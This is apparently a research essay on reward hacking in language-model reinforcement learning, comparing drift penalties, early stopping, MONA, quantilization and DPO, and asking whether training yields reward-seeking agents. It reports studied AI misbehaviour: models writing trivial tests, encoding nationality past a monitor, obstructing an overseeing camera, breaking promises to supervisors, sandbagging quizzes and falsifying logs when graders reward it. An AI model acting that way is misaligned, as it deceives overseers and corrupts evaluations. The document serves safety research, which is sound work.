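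A direct test would train PPO and a critic-free method from the same model, on the same exploitable reward, with the same number of answers. None of the experiments above did this. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) implements both PPO and GRPO, but its PPO version also has a drift penalty, a length penalty and a replay buffer. A fair comparison would have to match these across methods and repeat the runs, because the onset of hacking varies so much. If the critic served only as a baseline, both methods should in theory optimise the same flawed reward. PPO might start hacking sooner with small batches, because its gradient estimates are less noisy.

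*Unlocking the Critic* provides the closest comparison. It used a frozen critic's score as the reward, and accuracy rose and then fell about as far with group-relative weights as with a critic baseline. These appear to be single runs, so they can't reveal a small difference, but removing the critic baseline didn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward.

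## What would lower optimisation pressure, if removing the critic does not?

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training pushes a policy towards whatever scores higher. To lower it, developers have to change the objective, restrict how far the policy can move, or train for less time. Removing the critic does none of these. Lowering the pressure also means losing some of the good answers that ordinary training would have produced.

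### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The most common restriction is the drift penalty from earlier sections. If π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, the objective becomes

J_β(π) = E[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the policy writes, so the penalty grows as some answers become much more likely than they were at the start.

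Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if many others are nearly as good. The penalty changes this, and a short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the new optimum. Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so we can combine them:

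J_β(π) = −β E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)))]

Dividing the expression under π(y) by its sum over all answers, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*.

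Suppose a behaviour earns 1 more reward than anything else the model might do. At the optimum, its odds are its starting odds multiplied by exp(1/β). The table gives its final probability for two starting probabilities.

| Penalty β | Starts at 0.01 | Starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.000003 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.022 |
| 0.04 | almost exactly 1 | 0.99999 |

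With β = 1 the behaviour stays rare, but with β = 0.1 it takes over if it started at a probability of 0.01. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common value in training with verifiable rewards, and uses 1 only as a stress test. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. With 0/1 rewards the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the exponent.

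These are the best policies for each objective, and a training run may not reach them. A model that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour may never sample it, whatever β is.

The formula also gives a correct answer and a hack the same multiplier if they earn the same reward, so the penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities at its starting value. If every question in Moya and colleagues' two-digit verifier task had started with the average mix of correct answers and hacks, the optimum with a small penalty would have about 44% correct answers, compared with the 2.2% that GRPO reached without a penalty. But the penalty can also prevent training from reducing hacking. In one case in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made hacking less common than the base model's behaviour would predict. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy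 from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Does the penalty work in practice?

The evidence that the KL penalty prevents reward hacking is mixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on scores from a smaller judge, then checked the results with a stronger one. They found similar reward hacking with no penalty and with penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. This is unsurprising given the formula, because GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations. Even with β = 0.1, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000.

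Stronger penalties seemed to help in the conciseness experiment described earlier, where the runs that produced meaningless symbols all had a weak penalty or none. Mroueh also cites a 2024 finding that models hacked verifiable formatting rewards when the penalty was weak. How strong the penalty has to be depends on how rare the hack is at first and how much more reward it earns, and developers usually know neither in advance.

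A strong penalty also slows learning that the developers want, because it applies equally to drift from a dangerous new habit and drift from a better way of doing algebra. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared values of β from 0 to 0.1 during maths training. Larger penalties better preserved the model's ability to predict ordinary text but considerably reduced its maths performance. One alternative steers training towards flat regions, where small parameter changes have little effect on the objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results with this method than with a KL penalty across several tasks.

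Many recipes for training reasoning models now leave the penalty out. DAPO omits it, as *BFS-PO* (2026) notes. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to 0 because the penalty would discourage behaviours that the starting model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because the policy and the frozen copy didn't both fit into the memory of two GPUs.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that the penalty made more sense for learned reward models, whose training data came from the starting model. A program that checks a final answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy drifts. This is a good argument when the checker is complete, but a test suite with a loophole can become less accurate as the policy drifts, just as a learned reward can.

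Without the penalty, nothing in the objective limits drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that a model's language can drift arbitrarily far while training continues to maximise expected reward. The proof doesn't show that this will happen, and little drift may be necessary on tasks the model can already do.

### Stopping earlier

Training for fewer steps or with a lower learning rate leaves the objective unchanged but moves the policy less far towards maximising it. This helps when higher reward means better behaviour early in training but not later.

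Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with PPO. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true objective, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements. They then trained a policy on the imitations. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score approximately followed

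true score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Beyond that point, more training lowers the true score.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty made the true score level off earlier but didn't raise it at any given distance from the starting model. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping but warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. If they are right, a developer who can identify the best stopping point gains little from the penalty.

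Finding the right point to stop training requires a measure of true performance other than the reward. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out legal questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. The training reward rose throughout. The size of the drop is uncertain with only 84 questions, but stopping after a tenth of the run would already have been too late.

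The best stopping point can come much later on other tasks. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward-model score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Instead of stopping early, they had a language model look for recurring flaws during training and write penalties for them, which made longer training useful. This method corrects the reward but does not reduce the pressure to raise it.

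Early stopping may also be useful when the reward is the correctness of a maths answer. *ARMOR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until validation performance began to fall, then went back to the best checkpoint. Penalising drift from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly, so a drift penalty can't always replace stopping at the right time.

### Rewarding each step by approval

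Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the policy maximises

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In a REINFORCE update, the weight of an action would then depend only on its own step's reward and approval, instead of the total reward from that step onwards.

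The approval is necessary because immediate rewards alone can be badly misleading. In the example from Nota and Thomas, an update that used only immediate rewards led to a return of −99 instead of 99.

MONA addresses *multi-step* reward hacking, in which a model needs at least two steps to get the unearned reward. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

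Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn 0.1 in the first step, and the program then earns an average of 0.95 with simple tests and 0.5 with thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.05 for simple tests and 0.6 for thorough ones, so it favours simple tests. MONA leaves the later reward out when it trains the first step. Both kinds of test then earn 0.1, so training does not favour either.

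In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each one from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

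This result depended much more on whether the first step got credit for the second step's reward than on the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still encoded the information in the tone.

The third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one block, but the agent could obstruct its view and push in a second block. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA didn't.

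MONA's approval must not depend on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated it by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, the policy learned to pass nationality to that copy, and the hacking returned. MONA also does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that contains the expected outputs of its own tests. For a maths question with one answer and one reward, the whole answer is a single step, so MONA would be the same as ordinary training.

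MONA's drawback is that the policy can't learn a good long-term strategy unless the overseer recognises its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of what MONA would probably miss, and they don't recommend the method for current systems. They also don't claim that it always prevents hacks, since a policy can happen to take the first step of one for other reasons. The programming experiment trained a value network under both methods, so the shorter horizon reduced the pressure, not the absence of a critic.

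### Sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), limits the search more directly. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human might take, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of actions. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the trusted actions, and with q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution.

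A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.01 can't exceed 0.1, and one that starts at one in a million can't exceed one in 100,000. The KL optimum with β = 0.04 could raise both to almost 1. If actions cause harm that the score leaves out, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on this harm achieves a higher expected score.

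*Best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, has a similar limit. An answer must appear among the n samples to win, so its probability can rise at most n-fold. Even so, in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score could also fall as a larger n selected more strongly for the imitation's score.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In one, Hopper, a simulated figure earned reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. The quantilizers learned to copy only the best-scoring human demonstrations. In all three games, they did better at the real task than agents that maximised the misleading reward. However, only the strictest quantilizer in Hopper did clearly better than an agent that copied every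 demonstration, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than such an agent in the other two games. Most of the benefit may therefore come from staying close to human behaviour.

Quantilization depends heavily on the trusted distribution. If one action in a million would be catastrophic, making it ten times as likely may be unacceptable. The limit on this increase also multiplies over repeated choices. An agent that quantilizes ten steps in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely, so the guarantee is useful only if it covers the whole sequence. The forum post *when to use quantilization* adds that the guarantee assumes hidden effects can be much worse than expected but not much better. If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has a guarantee.

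### Imitating fixed data

Imitation removes the return from the objective altogether. In supervised fine-tuning, which Zeng and colleagues describe as the usual step before reinforcement learning, the model maximises

E[log π(y)]

where the average runs over answers in a fixed dataset, not over the model's own. The reward doesn't appear anywhere. If the people who wrote the answers solve 30% of the problems, a perfect imitator also solves 30%, and a model that had solved 50% before would get worse.

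This means giving up any systematic way of doing better than the data. MONA can do better, at least in theory. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert.

Imitation can still teach a model bad behaviour or change it a lot. The model copies bad examples along with good ones, and the fine-tuning data in *Countdown-Code* contained enough hacks to make later reinforcement learning go wrong. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning moved models' behaviour further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did. But the reinforcement learning had a KL penalty, and adding one to the fine-tuning reduced its drift too, so the difference reflects the penalty more than imitation itself.

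### Fine-tuning on the model's own successes

Some methods use the same code as imitation learning but still raise expected return. One is repeated rejection sampling, in which each round fine-tunes the latest model only on its own correct answers. Each round looks like supervised learning, but the reward determines which answers enter the dataset, and the objective is close to the logarithm of the success rate.

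The repetition matters as much as the filter. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) connects KL-penalised training with fine-tuning on reward-weighted answers. If each of the starting model's answers gets a weight of exp(R/β), a model that fits the weighted data perfectly is the optimum π\* from above. Now repeat this with answers from the new model. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

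π_ref(y) exp(kR(y)/β)

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore have the same result as one round with β = 0.1. The behaviour that started at 0.01 reaches 0.027 after one round and 0.996 after ten. Fine-tuning once on a fixed set of successes limits the pressure, but sampling a new set from each new model removes that limit.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The method nevertheless comes from the KL-penalised objective. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives

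R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, says that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The term with Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Replacing π\* with the policy π gives a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

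If the preference model is right and the data cover all possible answers, the policy that minimises the average loss also maximises the inferred reward minus the KL penalty. The optimisation pressure can be considerable. If people prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons, the inferred reward gap is about 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by about 22,000.

Real datasets cover few answers, and ordinary DPO doesn't sample new ones during training, so it can't find and reinforce a hack as GRPO can. DPO can still over-optimise, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for PPO also fitted these methods well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length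 didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that these methods get worse when the policy moves far from the starting model.

| Change made | Objective afterwards | Does training still push expected return up? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a drift penalty | E[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref) | Yes, until a further gain would cost more in drift than it adds in reward |
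| Train less | Unchanged | Yes, until training stops |
| Use MONA | Each step's immediate reward plus approval | Not directly: later rewards no longer count towards earlier steps |
| Use a quantilizer | Match the top fraction q of a trusted distribution | Only up to the average of that fraction |
| Imitate fixed data | Log-probability of the data | No, though it rises if the data are better than the model |
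| Fine-tune repeatedly on the model's own successes | Logarithm of the success rate | Yes |
| Use DPO | Fit to preferences, with the KL-penalised optimum as the ideal solution | Yes, for the reward that the preferences imply, minus the drift penalty |

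## Does a return-maximising training rule produce a return-maximising agent?

A return-maximising training rule does not necessarily produce a return-maximising agent. Training can raise expected return without making it high, and even a policy that gets a high return may not choose its actions for that purpose. The earlier sections describe the direction of the training updates, but what the trained policy aims at, if anything, depends on how it chooses its actions.

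*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a video-game agent earned reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, so it did well in training without aiming for reward. A policy can also aim for reward and fail to get it, for example by misjudging what its *grader*, the process that scores its output, will accept.

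The expected return, J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y), depends on the probability of each answer but not on the computation that produced the answer, so it doesn't determine what the policy aims for. If two policies give every answer the same probability on every training question, they have the same expected return, and a perfect critic would predict the same value for both, even if one tries to solve the problem and the other tries to satisfy the grader.

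### Bostrom's learners and Turner's objection

The claim that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward is often traced to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom describes learning algorithms that gradually build an evaluation function, such as a backgammon program that gets better at estimating which positions lead to reward. If such an agent has a final goal at all, Bostrom writes, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward". An agent that understood the world well enough would then be likely to *wirehead*, which means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task.

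The term "return-maximising agent" fits DQN, which takes the action with the highest predicted return. But the predictions come from past training and can be wrong in new situations, so DQN maximises its estimate of return, which may differ from the actual return.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward usually doesn't become the trained agent's goal. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. The robot processes images of rubbish and bins while it works, so Turner expects training to strengthen its ability to recognise and pick up rubbish. This process doesn't require the robot to represent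 the button or to have button presses as a goal.

The REINFORCE update fits this account. The reward multiplies ∇ log π after the policy has acted, and the policy normally doesn't receive it as an input. Turner originally also wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but later corrected this. The gradient points in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely, and following it can change computations that had little to do with choosing that action.

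Training selects policies for high reward, but this doesn't guarantee an agent that tries to maximise reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness even though most people don't try to maximise it. Selection for reward also favours seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward. These arguments don't establish how often training produces a reward maximiser.

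### Why gradient descent might favour aiming for reward

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, challenged this in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He agrees that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy and that trained policies probably aren't pure optimisers of anything. But he argues that if a system understands its situation well, choosing actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to find policies that do this.

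The argument depends on differences between the reward and the task. Suppose a coding model could follow either of two strategies. Fixing the bug succeeds on 60% of tasks. Writing whatever the tests will accept succeeds on 60% of ordinary tasks and on all of the 5% of tasks that have a loophole. The second strategy's expected return is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.62, so training favours it slightly. If no tests had loopholes, training would favour neither strategy. If reasoning about the tests lowered the second strategy's success rate on ordinary tasks to 57%, its expected return would be 0.59, and training would favour fixing the bug.

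A model could earn the same extra reward through a narrow habit, such as always rewriting the test file, without thinking about the grader. Aiming for reward has an advantage over such habits when training includes many different loopholes, because one general strategy can exploit them all. Christiano's argument is therefore more persuasive for a capable model trained on thousands of varied tasks than for a small model trained on one puzzle.

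Turner replied to Christiano with an example about exploration. Suppose an agent has always earned a reward of 1 for eating raspberries, and a maze now contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it may stay out of the maze to protect its current preference, so training will never reinforce eating blueberries. Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee the update could also foresee the larger reward, and that existing planning algorithms would collect it. What the agent does depends on what already drives its choices, so the example shows that training needn't produce a reward optimiser, but not that it's unlikely to.

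The exploration problem is easier to overcome with language models, because their pretraining data usually includes text about reinforcement learning. *Demand characteristics* describes how this could lead to reward-seeking. A model with some information about its training can reason about what the grader rewards, and if that reasoning leads to high-scoring answers, training reinforces it. According to the 2022 essay, Turner hadn't yet tried to analyse how starting from a pretrained language model would change the argument.

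### Which algorithms do these arguments concern?

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner quotes Bostrom's statement that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise reward, and calls it "nonsense". Turner's reason is that modern methods use reward to control the strength of parameter updates. One commenter, who also argued that pure REINFORCE doesn't really maximise reward, replied that PPO dates from 2017, so Bostrom's 2014 book must have been about other algorithms, and cited its passage on evaluation functions as evidence. The other side answered that PPO is a modified version of REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992.

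Both sides are right about the history, since Bostrom's passage describes systems that learn values and policy-gradient methods already existed. But whether an algorithm has a critic doesn't determine whether the arguments apply to it. PPO has a critic, and Turner's note on the scope of the 2022 essay lists it alongside REINFORCE. PPO uses its critic to help calculate updates, whereas DQN uses its value network to choose actions. Bostrom's argument applies most directly to systems that use predictions of reward to decide what to do.

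AlphaZero is a harder case, argued at length in the thread. Turner argues that training a value network on reward and then searching with it doesn't make the whole system aim for reward, since it may pursue something that only accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. Another participant answers that with enough search, AlphaZero's choices depend on the real result at the end of each line of play, so errors in its value network stop affecting them. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says that such a system would count as reward-driven if most of its optimisation came from direct search, and notes that AlphaZero was still extremely good without search. Developers could measure how much search contributes by comparing a system's performance with and without it.

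A critical review of the essay defends Bostrom with a different argument, that if a system would be dangerous when training worked perfectly, we shouldn't expect imperfect training to make it safe while leaving it highly capable. This is a fair warning against treating "reward isn't the target" as reassuring, since the policy may end up with some other unwanted target. Turner doesn't claim that alignment is easy, and the essay doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Turner answered "You train for agency, you might well get agency" when asked about very long training on the outcomes of varied tasks.

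### What the missing critic takes away

Removing the critic removes one explicit place where the training system stores predictions of reward. If the critic shares layers with the policy, training it can also shape what the policy represents, so removing it may change the policy's internal computations. But removing it doesn't change which policies earn more reward. In the coding example, aiming for the tests earns an extra 0.02 whether the baseline comes from a group mean or a perfect critic.

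A policy can also develop estimates of its own success without a critic. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such estimates in Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They compared the model's activations just before and just after the text satisfied the rule.

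The researchers used the difference between the two as a direction in the model's activations, which also tracked the model's confidence on competition maths problems. Activations were further along this direction for correct code than for versions with errors. Pushing the activations towards low value made the model backtrack more often, and pushing them towards high value made it backtrack less often.

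Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model with direct preference optimisation, each to prefer a particular word. This method has no critic and does not train the model to predict value. Even so, the preferred word had the highest internal value in 36.2% of tests after training, up from 21% before.

These estimates track how well the model is doing at its current activity, which may differ from how much training reward it would get. They affect whether the model continues with an approach, but the experiments showed no sign that they determine which option it picks. Raising the model's internal value for a word in the user's list didn't make it choose that word more often. So a policy trained without a critic can estimate how well it is doing, but that doesn't make it a reward optimiser.

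### Instrumental behaviour without a value network

Some arguments about AI risk don't depend on an agent wanting reward. According to these arguments, agents with very different goals would take similar intermediate steps, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these steps help with almost any goal. Such behaviour is called *instrumental*.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical version that doesn't depend on a value network. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and he picks the outcome with the highest utility. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. One of the fruits gets the 10 in four of them, so most assignments lead Pac-Man to stay alive.

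In general, let θ be the settings of a decision-maker, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The decision-maker is *retargetable* from A to B if rearranging θ in some fixed way always turns a preference for A into a preference for B. If n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same settings twice, then among all the rearrangements of θ,

number that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

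In the Pac-Man example, A is death, B is survival and n is 2, which matches the four assignments against two.

The theorem doesn't specify how the decision-maker works. Turner and Tadepalli also apply it to a rule that picks an outcome at random and to one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if it is 1. Neither rule predicts reward. A rule that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because no rearrangement changes what it does.

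A value network isn't enough to make a system retargetable either. DQN has one, but in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge it explores too poorly to leave the first room, no matter how the developers divide the reward among the game's items. An algorithm that explores further can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Swapping the two rewards would then change where it goes.

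The same reasoning applies to GRPO. Swapping the rewards of two answers redirects the model if it samples both, but not if it never samples the newly rewarded one. Retargetability depends on what the policy samples, and a critic doesn't change that directly.

Turner and Tadepalli's argument assumes that different rewards would lead the trained policy to different final outcomes, and that most of these outcomes require power. It doesn't need a value network. They call it speculation that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent. They add that the result is less worrying if developers can redirect the agent only between immediate actions, and that it doesn't prove anyone will build an agent that seeks power over people.

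To predict what a particular agent will do, we must also assume that its reward is typical of the possible rearrangements. This is the weakest step, because developers choose rewards deliberately. Turner now regards the paper as an irrelevant counting argument and, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, regrets the thousands of hours spent on such theorems. In that essay he mainly criticises a different counting argument, that training will produce AIs that secretly pursue their own goals because most of the possible high-scoring models do. By the same reasoning, trained networks should fail on new data, since far more functions fit only the training data than fit new data as well, but trained networks often succeed. Thorstad criticises the power-seeking theorems directly in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and argues that the leading ones face five challenges. One can reasonably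 doubt that the theorems predict how trained models will behave, but not because the training method lacks a critic network.

### Do trained models reason about their grader?

Researchers can examine this question directly in large language models. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model o3, before any safety training. *Metagaming* means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general increased on both alignment and capability tests.

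Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which rose steadily in one test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for a grader in its working environment. But in a test where it could falsify its answers to a safety review board, its rate of misaligned actions had no significant net change, so writing about the grader more often didn't always change what the model did.

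Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether beliefs about the grader affect behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of o3 checkpoints (versions saved during training) on invented documents such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

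A checkpoint from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The odds of breaking the promise were therefore about twice as high with the first set of documents as with the second for the early checkpoint, and 68 times as high for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading the documents, so most of the difference comes from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty, which broke its promise much less often.

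The design sets the grader against another authority because a model that learns only that the grader prefers double quotes may start using them on the assumption that users prefer them too. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against other authorities in 14 evaluations, using harmless choices of coding style. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its preferences among the other three changed much less. The trend was clear on average but weak or uncertain in some evaluations.

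They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. In a test of one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the reward-hacking version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Training a model to exploit its reward can therefore make it more responsive to what it believes the grader wants, though the size of the effect varies a lot.

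Some people doubt that this amounts to pursuing a goal. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptic suggests that a Claude Opus model may be "just obeying an overpowering urge" instead of trying to satisfy anyone. A fixed urge wouldn't explain the promise experiment, because the late checkpoint's behaviour changed so much with its beliefs about the grader. But the experiment can't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes both.

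In this experiment, the late checkpoint came close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. This makes it hard now to defend Turner's 2024 statement that nobody had trained a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. The narrower claim, that reward needn't become an agent's main goal, is still sound. The o3 results come mostly from coding tasks and two tests of honesty. The early checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader.

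There is also evidence that representing the grader helps a model score well, as we would expect from Christiano's argument. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from those that are harder, and that this distinction grows during training. When researchers steered the model's activations against its representation of the grader, its training reward fell. None of these studies compares training with and without a critic, so they don't show whether a critic makes such representations more or less likely.

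Later alignment training didn't reliably remove the reasoning from o3. The table compares the model at the end of its capability training with the version OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately underperforming on a quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

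Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a third test, an impossible coding task. The improvement in the log test is large, but OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to act well for the intended reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.
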